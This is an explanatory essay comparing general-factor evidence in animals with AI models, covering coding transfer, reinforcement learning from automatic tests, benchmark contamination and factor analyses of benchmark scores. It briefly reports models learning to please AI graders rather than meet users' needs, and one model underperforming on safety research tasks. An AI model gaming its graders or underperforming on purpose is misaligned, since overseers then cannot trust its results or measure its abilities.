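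The factors that did appear were also odd. Birds that scored high on them relearned colours quickly and did well on the worm tasks, but pecked more at the transparent tube instead of going round to its open end. Psychologists use both relearning and the tube task to measure self-control, so the same birds seemed to have good self-control on one test and poor self-control on the other.

Different tasks may also explain why two test batteries for magpies gave different results. In an earlier battery of four physical tasks, one component explained 64.6% of the variance, compared with 41% when Blackburn and colleagues included a social task. The batteries differed in other ways too, and one social task can't establish a separate social ability. Still, a factor based only on physical tasks is weak evidence about whether the same birds are good at learning from others.

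The general factor may also reflect different things in different species. Flaim and Blaisdell note that learning a simple association between a cue and a reward contributes to the general factor in mice and birds. In one early experiment with children, performance on a similarly simple task was unrelated to IQ. Harder tasks, such as learning arbitrary pairs of words, show a clearer link. One explanation is that a simple task is new and difficult for an animal that has never been in an experiment, but familiar to a child who has been to school. If so, the same task might measure different things in animals and children.

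Test scores also group differently in chimpanzees and children. When Esther Herrmann and colleagues re-examined their large comparison of the two, the children's scores formed three groups: spatial, physical and social. The chimpanzees' scores formed only two, one for spatial tasks and the other for a mixture of physical and social tasks.

### A fish without a factor

The correlations might also arise because healthy, well-fed animals do better at everything. If so, every species with a brain would show a general factor, and that factor would have little to do with reasoning. A species without a general factor would count against this explanation. Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022), in *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish*, looked for such a species and chose the cleaner wrasse.

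Bonin and colleagues gave wild-caught cleaner wrasses four tasks: relearning a rule after it reversed, getting round a barrier, comparing numbers, and feeding against their preference. The data cover 69 fish, more than in most of the bird studies, and none of the correlations between tasks was significant. This is unlikely to mean that the fish were bad at everything, because the species does well on some demanding tasks. Bonin and colleagues add that cleaner wrasses can put off a reward about as well as some primates.

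Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, disagree with that conclusion. They weighted the four scores equally and found that the resulting factor's share of the variance did not differ significantly from the average in 12 other groups of animals. This is weak support for a general factor in the fish, because an equally weighted total of four unrelated scores would account for 25% of the variance, and the failure to find a difference may only mean that the estimates were imprecise.

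A better objection is that the tasks may have been noisy. Gingins, Marcadier and colleagues (2018), in *The performance of cleaner wrasse, Labroides dimidiatus, in a reversal learning task*, found that the species' performance on relearning changed with the experimental set-up. The evidence leans against a general factor in cleaner wrasses, but it comes from a single battery of tests and doesn't show whether other fish have one.

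### Comparing primate species

At least among primates, comparisons between species have produced more consistent results than test batteries given within a single species. In 2006, Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson combined published experiments that tested primates on nine kinds of task, including reversal learning, tool use and following hidden objects. They estimated one overall ability for each genus, a group of closely related species. Their estimates were higher for great apes than for other primates, and they found little sign that particular genera were especially good at particular kinds of task.

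*General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) reports that when two genera had done the same task, the one with the higher overall ability did better 85% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so that single number clearly captures something, but it was wrong in about one comparison in seven.

Banerjee and colleagues applied the same method to individuals of one species. They gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey. Every task loaded positively on a general factor, but most loadings were low, ranging from 0.25 to 0.54. When two monkeys were compared on a task, the one with higher overall ability did better only 64.5% of the time, compared with 85% for primate genera. If the tasks were about equally noisy and the two factors reflect similar things, this gap suggests that primate genera differ much more in general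 ability than individual tamarins do.

Another approach is to count what primates do outside experiments. In 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland searched about 4,000 articles for reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or enclosed food). They compared 62 species on these counts and on diet breadth, the share of fruit in the diet and group size. One component accounted for 47% of the variance. All four kinds of behaviour loaded on it, and diet breadth did to some extent.

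This result makes it less likely that laboratory conditions alone produced the pattern in the experiments. But the counts partly overlap. For example, a chimpanzee that fishes termites out of a mound with a stick is both using a tool and extracting hidden food. The counts also measure only what species actually do, so a species that never needs tools will score low even if it could learn to use them.

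### Self-control in 36 species

A common measure for all animals would have to work beyond primates. The largest attempt at such a comparison, by Evan MacLean and colleagues in 2014, tested self-control in 567 animals from 36 species, including apes, monkeys, dogs, elephants, rodents and several birds. In one task, an animal repeatedly found food in one place, then saw someone move it and had to resist searching the old place. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of reaching straight for the food.

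Species with larger brains tended to do better, and absolute brain volume mattered more than brain size relative to the body. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but those that lived in larger groups did not.

This comparison was impressive, but it tested only self-control, so it can't show whether the same species would also lead at memory, navigation or learning from others. Even the species' rankings on the tube test don't closely follow brain size. In 2016, Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens did about as well on it as great apes, although a raven's brain is many times smaller than a chimpanzee's. The pheasants' results on the tube test also conflicted with their results on relearning, so it's unclear how well the tube test measures self-control in every species.

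### The argument over general intelligence in animals

In 2017, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik made an influential case that some animals have general intelligence. They argued that the evidence from rodents and primates was consistent with a general ability to reason and behave flexibly, but that a statistical factor alone wasn't enough to establish this. They said researchers should also test whether the factor predicts how animals deal with new problems. Burkart later worked on the wrasse experiment, which shows that she was willing to look for species that lack the factor.

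Many biologists had assumed instead that evolution builds specialised abilities, or modules, such as the nutcracker's memory for places, to solve problems that matter to a species. Burkart and colleagues replied that some specialised skills develop automatically, with fixed content, while others start as slow, effortful learning and become automatic with practice, as reading does in people. An animal with general intelligence could therefore acquire many narrow skills.

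They also explained why a general ability might evolve despite its drawbacks. Young animals that can learn from experienced ones waste less time on trial and error, so a flexible mind is more useful in species with good opportunities for social learning. This is plausible for apes, which spend years with their mothers, but it doesn't explain general factors in animals that learn little from each other.

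Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea objected that associative learning could explain good results across many of the tasks, and van Horik's later work on pheasants supports this objection. Other critics pointed to studies such as one from 2012, in which Federica Amici and colleagues analysed the scores of individuals from seven primate species and argued for several distinct abilities rather than a general one. Allowing for learned skills also makes the theory harder to test, because a specialised skill then counts against general intelligence only if someone can show it develops without much learning.

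The two sides may be less opposed than they seem. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish how a mind is organised from why individuals differ. Individuals whose brains consisted entirely of specialised systems would still show a general factor if, for example, some had healthier nerve cells that improved every system. A test battery would also miss a general ability that hardly varied between individuals. General factors therefore can't establish how animal minds work, although they do show how well one score can summarise several.

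The evidence supports some generality among individual dogs, tamarins and probably mice, and a stronger tendency among primate genera. The results for birds are less robust because they depend so much on the choice of tasks. No measure yet ranks fish, birds and apes together across a broad range of abilities. The general factors within each group don't provide such a ranking, because each describes only that group.

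### How often the order would reverse

Even where a general tendency exists, it leaves room for many reversals. If scores on two tasks follow bell curves and correlate at $r$, the probability that a random pair of animals comes out in the same order on both tasks is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

At the average correlation of 0.18 that Poirier and colleagues found, an animal that beats another on one task has about a 56% chance of beating it on a second, so about 44% of pairs would swap places. With a correlation of 0.5, which would be high for animals, a third of pairs would still swap.

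Primate genera would change order less often. If overall ability predicts which of two genera does better on a task 85% of the time, it has a correlation of about 0.89 with performance on each task, which implies a correlation of about 0.79 between two tasks. On these assumptions, roughly one pair of genera in five would change order from one task to the next.

As more tasks are added, it becomes rarer for one animal to beat another on all of them. With three tasks that correlate at 0.18, one animal would be ahead on all three in only about a third of pairs, compared with a quarter if the tasks were unrelated. For primate genera, one genus would be ahead on all three in nearly 70% of pairs, and that share would fall further with a fourth or fifth task.

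## Does skill at coding carry over to other tasks in AI models?

Some skill at coding carries over to other tasks, but a model can lead the field at one kind of computer work and be far behind at another. If intelligence were a single quantity, a model that pulled ahead in coding should pull ahead elsewhere too. AI models are useful for testing this because developers can give them far more practice at one task than anyone could give a pheasant, then see what else they have become good at. Coding is one of the easiest skills for a model to practise.

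### Why coding can run ahead

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it some ability in almost every subject that people write about. Developers then add *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and a reward strengthens whatever worked. The Indian Express gives the example of models that work through thousands of mathematics problems and learn which methods lead to the right answer. Programs suit this method because a computer can run them and check the result. One common version works like this:

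1. The developer chooses a task, such as a program with a known bug, and writes tests that the program should pass once the bug is gone.
2. The model makes several attempts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random.
3. A computer runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.
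5. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely.
6. The loop starts again with another task.

In symbols, the change to the parameters $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $y_i$ at task $x$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces that attempt. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to change the parameters to make the attempt more likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success is weighted by +0.75 and each failure by −0.25. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need many tasks that the model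 can solve some of the time.

Once the tasks exist, the loop doesn't need a person, so a developer can run it for millions of attempts. Many other tasks lack an automatic check. Two examples from AI safety research are forecasting the risks of future AI systems and detecting when a model is being deceptive (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026, *TASTE*). No program can quickly check whether a novel is good or whether a business plan will still look wise in five years. Developers can use ratings from people or another AI model instead, but people are slow and expensive, and the model being trained may learn to please the rater rather than do the task well.

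Parts of programming also lack a good check. Tests can show that a program gives the right output, but not that it is the program the user wanted. The AI commentator Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). He adds that it seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's impression, but it is what you might expect from heavy training on automatic rewards.

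### Kimi K3.1 Pro's peak

Kimi K3.1 Pro does unusually well on one benchmark compared with its results on others. That benchmark is Terminal-Bench 4.0, which it led in October 2026. It tests work in a command line, a text window where the user types instructions to the computer. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* describes 66 tasks that cover software, machine learning, science, security, hardware and media, so even this "coding" test is fairly varied.

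Kimi is nevertheless a general model. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, accepted images and video as well as text, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was then second on a test of office work.

Because some benchmarks are harder than others, it helps to compare Kimi with the best model on each.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best model | Kimi's score as a share of the best |
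|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67% | 67% (Kimi) | 100% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 45% | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) | 63% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | probably 28% or less | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 61% or less |
| HLE-Diamond | 37% | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 54% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 34% | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) | 54% |

Kimi's FrontierCode figure is an inference. Artificial Analysis counts Kimi among the open-weights models, whose parameters developers publish or have promised to publish, and reports that the best of these on FrontierCode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%. Kimi therefore scored at most 28%.

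Kimi's skill with the command line doesn't extend to all of coding. FrontierCode tests whether the people who maintain a piece of software would accept the model's change, which is a different requirement from completing a task in a terminal. An attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. Kimi was also not close to the leaders on Terminal-Bench-Science, where the tasks take place in a terminal but involve scientific research.

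The evidence that Kimi's abilities are uneven is stronger than the evidence that it ranks first on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In late November it still led that benchmark, with 67.2% to 65.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but two points amount to little more than one task out of 66. Its 31-point deficit on HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question exam, is much less likely to be due to chance.

### When a peak is partly memory

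A high score can also overstate a model's skill if the test questions were in its training data. Test questions and their solutions end up on the internet, where developers collect training text. Suppose a model can solve 55% of new tasks but has memorized the answers to 15% of the tasks in a test. It will score about 62%, because it gets all of the memorized tasks right and 55% of the rest.

SWE-bench Verified is a popular coding benchmark made from real repairs to open-source software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed. Knowing the original repair helped because some of the tests required details that the task description left out. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to its problems, and it stopped reporting the scores.

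Kimi's two coding results could differ partly because Terminal-Bench tasks leaked into its training data. Open-source contributors helped build that benchmark, while FrontierCode's tasks are private. But there is no direct evidence that Moonshot trained Kimi on Terminal-Bench tasks, and its competitors could have trained on them too. The two benchmarks also have different requirements, which may be enough to explain the difference.

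Even without leaks, a model can score well on a benchmark and still do poorly at ordinary work, because ordinary work is rarely as well specified as a benchmark task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI, and the six included the top two models on Epoch's own capability index. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

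### Coding models and their siblings

Kimi differs from other companies' models in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of coding practice. A better test is to train one model further on software work and compare it with the original. OpenAI did roughly this in September 2025 with GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programmers. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5-Codex completed 51.3% of tasks that involved reorganising existing code, compared with 33.9% for GPT-5. On SWE-bench Verified, another coding test, it scored only slightly higher than GPT-5, 74.5% to 72.8%.

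The extra training doesn't seem to have made GPT-5-Codex worse at other work. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* reports that it tied for second place, at 87%, on a simulation of technical support for phone customers. General GPT-5 evidently did no better, or it would have been one of the leader's nearest rivals. So the model gained 17 points on one coding task and much less on another, with no visible loss at customer support. This evidence is limited, though, because it includes only one test outside coding, and a program can check the outcome of that test too.

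Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 are a less clear-cut pair, since neither is specialised for coding. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports nearly identical scores for the two. They tie at 161 on Epoch's index of software skills, Opus trails by 159 to 161 on the overall index, and they tie again on a broad expert exam.

People who used both Opus 5 and Mythos noticed a larger difference between them than the benchmarks showed. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos* describes Opus 5 as excellent at bounded tasks but less good at directing a large project, where it sometimes needed a person or another model to keep it on track. He speculates that Anthropic concentrated its training on bounded tasks. If he's right, that training improved the model mainly on bounded tasks, and the benchmarks didn't reveal this because they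 consist of such tasks.

### The case for transfer

The best evidence that training on code helps with other tasks comes from controlled training runs. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text and code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%, compared with training on text alone. Because the team controlled the training data, they could attribute the gains to the code. Code may help because it contains many explicit chains of steps, each depending on earlier ones.

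In the same experiment, adding code made the models about 12 times better at coding. The benefit to other tasks was tiny by comparison, which suggests that transfer is limited. But the models were far smaller than today's, and the experiment tested the effect of reading code, not of training through repeated attempts and rewards, which became much more important in later models.

Today, the best coding model is usually also well above average at other tasks, such as science or office work. Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode and also came first on the expert exam and the test of factual knowledge. When Opus 5 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led both Epoch's software index and its overall index.

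But this pattern could arise without transfer, because a company with more computing power, better data and better researchers can improve its models at everything at once. Similarly, a rich school may have both the best orchestra and the best football team, even though practicing the violin doesn't make anyone better at football. Transfer and shared resources probably both contribute, and comparing finished models can't separate their effects. Kimi shows that the pattern has large exceptions even among leading models.

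### Two tests of research judgement

Even within one profession, an AI model can be good at some skills and weak at others. AI researchers have to write code, decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and judge which projects deserve time and money. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure some of these skills separately.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. Each model worked on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data or improving a small language model. The tested model described an experiment, and a separate coding model wrote all the code, ran it and reported the results. The tested model then decided what to try next. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful chip for AI work.

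The benchmark compares how much computing a model and a human expert need to reach the same score:

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing the expert needs}}{\text{computing the model needs}}$$

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and gave them the same coding model and the same budget. The study compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task. Opus had a multiplier of 2.3, so a result that took the expert 40 hours of computing would take Opus about 17.

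This is an impressive result, but 2.3 is an average over tasks whose multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude. If a model were ten times as efficient as the expert on one task and a tenth as efficient on another, the averaging method would give it a multiplier of 1, the same as a model that equalled the expert on both. The average is also very uncertain because there were so few tasks, and the plausible range for Opus is 1.15 to 4.37.

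The models also had weaknesses that are not visible in the average. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, and then ignored improvements smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. The humans had no advantage in novelty, at least in this experiment, since none of the human submissions or the 540 model submissions contained a component that was new to the literature.

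Every TasteVal problem came with a quick, reliable score, so it suited reinforcement learning. Jaffe and Sherburn removed this score from four of the tasks, so the models didn't know how the benchmark would score their work and had to devise their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. These drops of about half suggest that the score had helped the models, but four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The comparison also favours the human experts, who had the score when they set the baseline.

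*TASTE*, the benchmark by Baig and colleagues, replaces the automatic score with expert judgement. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. To make their answers dependable, the researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where the judgements were confident and there was a clear gap between the two. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time.

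The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Tossing a coin for 92 pairs would give 50% on average, typically varying by about five points either way, so 60% is only borderline evidence of skill, particularly as it was the highest of many models' scores. Opus 5 was near chance here, although it roughly equalled the experts on the four TasteVal tasks with a known score.

Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that once a shortcut is removed from the test, scores fall from older models to newer ones, especially for OpenAI's models, and end up below chance.

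A model that couldn't judge the proposals should get about half the pairs right, so a score reliably below chance would suggest that the model can tell them apart but tends to choose the ones the researchers rejected. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that the models have a different research philosophy. Motivation or training could also matter. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, underperformed on safety research tasks, so a low score might not reflect the best such a model can do.

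The contrast between the two benchmarks is real, but differences in scoring complicate it. TasteVal scores a choice by what happens when someone runs the experiment, while *TASTE* scores it by whether experts agree, and their estimated agreement before the discussions was only 53%. Nobody knows whether the proposals the researchers preferred would have produced better science. Still, the results rule out treating a high TasteVal score as a measure of research judgement in general.

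Low scores of this kind may not last, because developers can sometimes turn expert judgement into training data. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, asked eleven leading models to judge the quality of research ideas in management, and found that they barely beat chance. Models trained on journals' publication decisions did much better. These models may have learned what editors like rather than which ideas are good, but the result suggests that the eleven models lacked feedback, not general intelligence.

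Gains on one hard-to-check research benchmark may not carry over easily to others. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators doubted that they would, and thought models would already be much stronger if they did.

### Jagged intelligence

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, named this kind of unevenness "jagged intelligence" in 2024. He wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, and that "it's not always obvious which is which". The Indian Express reports that Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer, told several chatbots that a car needed to go to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They recommended walking. Around the same time, AI models were solving five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

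Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, attributes the jaggedness of language models' abilities to the pressures that shape them. Animals evolved in a physical world where they had to find food, avoid predators and deal with rivals, and failing at any one of these could kill them. Language models first learn to imitate human text. Training then rewards them for solving particular kinds of problem, and companies favour versions that users like. Failing at one task, such as counting the letters in a word, doesn't end a model's existence, so nothing forces its developer to fix that weakness before the next release.

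This explains a good deal about models, but it understates how uneven animals' abilities are. The cleaner wrasse survives well despite failing simple memory tests, because natural selection works only against failures that matter where an animal lives. Both the fish and the coding model get an enormous number of chances to practise a narrow set of problems with quick feedback. But developers choose the model's problems and can add a new set of tasks within weeks, so a model's abilities can change much faster than a species'.

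AI models improved quickly at the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by experimenting. Ordinary people could solve them, but every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in 2026. Within months, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to R&D World, with the help of OpenAI software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step of the game to the next. The organisation behind the test had expected people to keep learning the games in fewer moves than AI models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra matched and then surpassed human efficiency.

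## Do AI benchmark scores reduce to one number?

AI benchmark scores largely reduce to one number, at least for the language models and benchmarks that researchers have compared so far. Across a large group of models, those that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, and this tendency is stronger than the similar one psychologists find in people. This is the best evidence for ranking AI models on a single scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead at terminal work stands out because it is an exception to this pattern.

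### A strong general factor

Ilić and Gignac began this line of research in 2023 with *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They treated 591 models as test-takers and twelve benchmarks as tests. Scores on different benchmarks correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call this factor "achievement" rather than "intelligence" because they thought the benchmarks mostly measured acquired knowledge.

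In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) instead found three factors across 27 tasks. They linked these factors to comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). But their data covered only 29 models, which is a small sample for deciding how many factors there are.

Newer data favour one factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) factor-analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. They used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data would produce. Only one factor met this test. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

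*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used a snapshot of the same firm's leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The twelve benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions, and included four "economic" benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. Complete scores were available for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Again, only one factor passed parallel analysis.

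*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure: the first component accounted for 90% of the variance among the 19 models that had scores on all five main benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models in total, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models from late 2025.

In people, *g* usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in test scores. A single number clearly captures a lot about a language model, but even with correlations as high as Zhu's, about one pair of models in five would change order from one benchmark to the next, much like primate genera.

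### What fell in "The Rise and Fall of G"

Two findings in Krakauer's paper are weaker evidence against a general factor than they seem. One is a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. That figure seems to contradict the paper's text, which gives a range of 0.42 to 0.96 for the correlations between benchmarks.

The two statements describe different sets of benchmarks. The range covers eight benchmarks and leaves out MMLU-Pro, while the 0.04 comes from a set of six that includes it. (The text adds to the confusion by reporting 28 correlations for the six benchmarks, which form only 15 pairs. Eight benchmarks form 28.)

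Coding and knowledge may still be related despite the low correlation. Only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks, and if the correlation was calculated from about that many, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. MMLU-Pro also has no scores for early models, so the comparison covers a narrower range of ability, which tends to weaken correlations. HumanEval's correlation with MMLU, an older and easier knowledge test, was at least 0.76 even after Krakauer removed the effect of release date.

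The other finding is the "fall" in the title, which is a drop in the share of the variance that the general factor accounted for among models released around the same time. On five benchmarks, the share was 92% for seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% for seven models from April to September 2024. Models did not become less capable, because newer ones scored higher on the general factor. Krakauer attributes the drop to specialisation. In the earlier period, developers mostly trained larger models on more data, and later they began to pursue different designs, such as models that reason at length before answering.

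This explanation is plausible, but with only seven models per period, a true correlation of 0.8 can easily appear as 0.7 or 0.9. The earlier period was also about twice as long as the later one, so there was more time for new models to improve at everything, which raises correlations.

Krakauer also reports a further drop to 64% on four benchmarks after September 2024, but that figure comes from only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real pattern, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty, and it would do so more often with four models.

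No second factor passed the test against chance in any period with enough models to run the test. Krakauer calls the results from such small samples provisional.

### Why the factor is so large

Suppose children aged 4 to 18 take a spelling test and do a long jump. The older children will mostly do better at both, so the scores will correlate strongly, even if good spellers of a given age jump no further than their classmates. If age accounts for 60% of the variance in each of five such tests, and the tests have nothing else in common, each pair of tests will correlate at 0.6 and the first principal component will account for 68% of the total variance. This general factor would be stronger than the one usually found in people's scores on mental tests, even though no single ability links spelling to jumping.

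Age has a milder effect among adults. *Reliability and validity of the UK Biobank cognitive tests* reports how several tests correlated with a short general examination of mental function. Adjusting for age reduced most of the correlations, including the one for a test of abstract patterns, which fell from 0.22 to 0.14. But the correlation for vocabulary rose from 0.38 to 0.43, probably because vocabulary holds up better with age than most other skills.

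AI models differ from each other much more than human adults do. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each main benchmark. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in its own collection, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and two models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

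The benchmarks are also fairly similar. All twelve in Zhu's main analysis use text. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had scores on it. Developers know which benchmarks customers look at, and they can work on all of them at once.

The strength of the general factor also depends on the choice of models. Nearly all of these are language models that developers wanted to be good at many things. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game go, could do nothing else. A sample with many such programs would show a much weaker general factor.

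### Comparing models of the same size or date

Researchers can estimate how strongly two benchmarks would correlate among models of the same date. If $r_{1d}$ and $r_{2d}$ are the benchmarks' correlations with release date, the adjusted correlation is

$$r_{12\cdot d} = \frac{r_{12}-r_{1d}r_{2d}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1d}^2)(1-r_{2d}^2)}}$$

Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.88 and date accounts for 60% of the variance in each. Adjusting for date lowers the correlation to $(0.88-0.6)/0.4 = 0.7$. Date explains much of the original correlation, but the benchmarks remain strongly correlated.

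Krakauer and Zhu adjusted for date because developers of the leading models rarely publish the sizes of their models, but the same calculation works for size, measured by the number of parameters. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied a similar adjustment to 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions, ranging from sorting out dates to recognising sarcasm.

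| Analysis | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Size | First component's share of all variance | about 62% | about 49% |
| Kearns | Size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Common variance is the variance that the benchmarks share. Zhu's figures come from an analysis that allowed three factors, because a single factor would account for all of the common variance by definition. The drop in that row is uncertain, with a plausible range from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33.

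The general factor shrinks in all these analyses but doesn't disappear. After Kearns' adjustment, about a third of model pairs would change order from one set of questions to another, up from 28%.

Kearns goes further and concludes that the dominant factor is illusory and mainly stands in for size. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size, the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, so none dominates. But this model also uses a different scale for scores, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom. When Kearns used the new scale without size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference.

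*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the same public leaderboard. It compared several explanations for the correlations between answers, using a measure of misfit on which 0 is perfect. The explanation with six unrelated abilities fit worst, at 0.09. One with a single general ability scored 0.06, and one with a general ability plus a specific ability for each benchmark scored 0.05.

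That combination was also better than the general ability alone at predicting answers that Hardy and colleagues had held back. It would tell a right answer from a wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the general ability alone. So the general factor is useful even with thousands of models, but the separate benchmarks still add information. Hardy and colleagues also found that larger models did better overall, although as size increased, scores could rise on one benchmark and fall on another.

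Large samples like this one contain less information than their size suggests, because many of the entries are modified copies of a few base models. A pattern across thousands of entries may therefore partly reflect the traits of a few model families.

Without adjustment for date or size, the general factor partly reflects real improvement, because newer and larger models are better at many things. It shows that a 2026 model will probably beat a 2023 model at almost everything. The adjusted factor instead shows how far a lead on one benchmark extends to others among models of the same age or size, which is more useful to someone choosing between current models.

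### Adding less familiar tasks

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three kinds of test that psychologists use on people. In the first, the test-taker works out the missing piece of a grid of patterns. In the second, they search boxes for hidden tokens without going back to empty ones. In the third, they sort cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning.

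The combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. This is good evidence for a broad factor, since the tests differ a lot from the usual exams and coding tasks. But the image version of the pattern test correlated with the same average at only 0.09. Its correlation with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, was 0.87 among the six models that had scores on both. These samples are tiny, so the true value of the 0.09 correlation could be moderately high. Still, visual puzzles may form a separate group that the standard average largely misses.

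The models also struggled with different things than people did. Adults averaged about 81% on the pattern puzzles when they were shown as images, but 43 to 44% on a version made of letters and symbols. The models generally did better with text. In the token search, people struggled to remember which boxes they had opened, while the models had a complete record of their moves but often failed to use it. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on one image version and 0.99 when the researchers also described the same situation in words.

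A wider range of tasks can also produce more factors. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarising, judging ethical questions and answering medical questions. They found eight factors. Tasks with the same question format could belong to different factors. For example, graduate-level science questions loaded on the factor for difficult reasoning, while a general trivia quiz loaded mainly on the factor for reading long documents.

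Maimon and colleagues found eight factors partly because of how they chose to count them. They kept every factor that accounted for more variance than a single average task, and they wanted the factors to cover 85% of the variance in total. Parallel analysis usually keeps fewer factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the field's conflicting results partly to tests that cover too narrow a range of abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble a wide enough range of tests for people, and AI models may need a different set.

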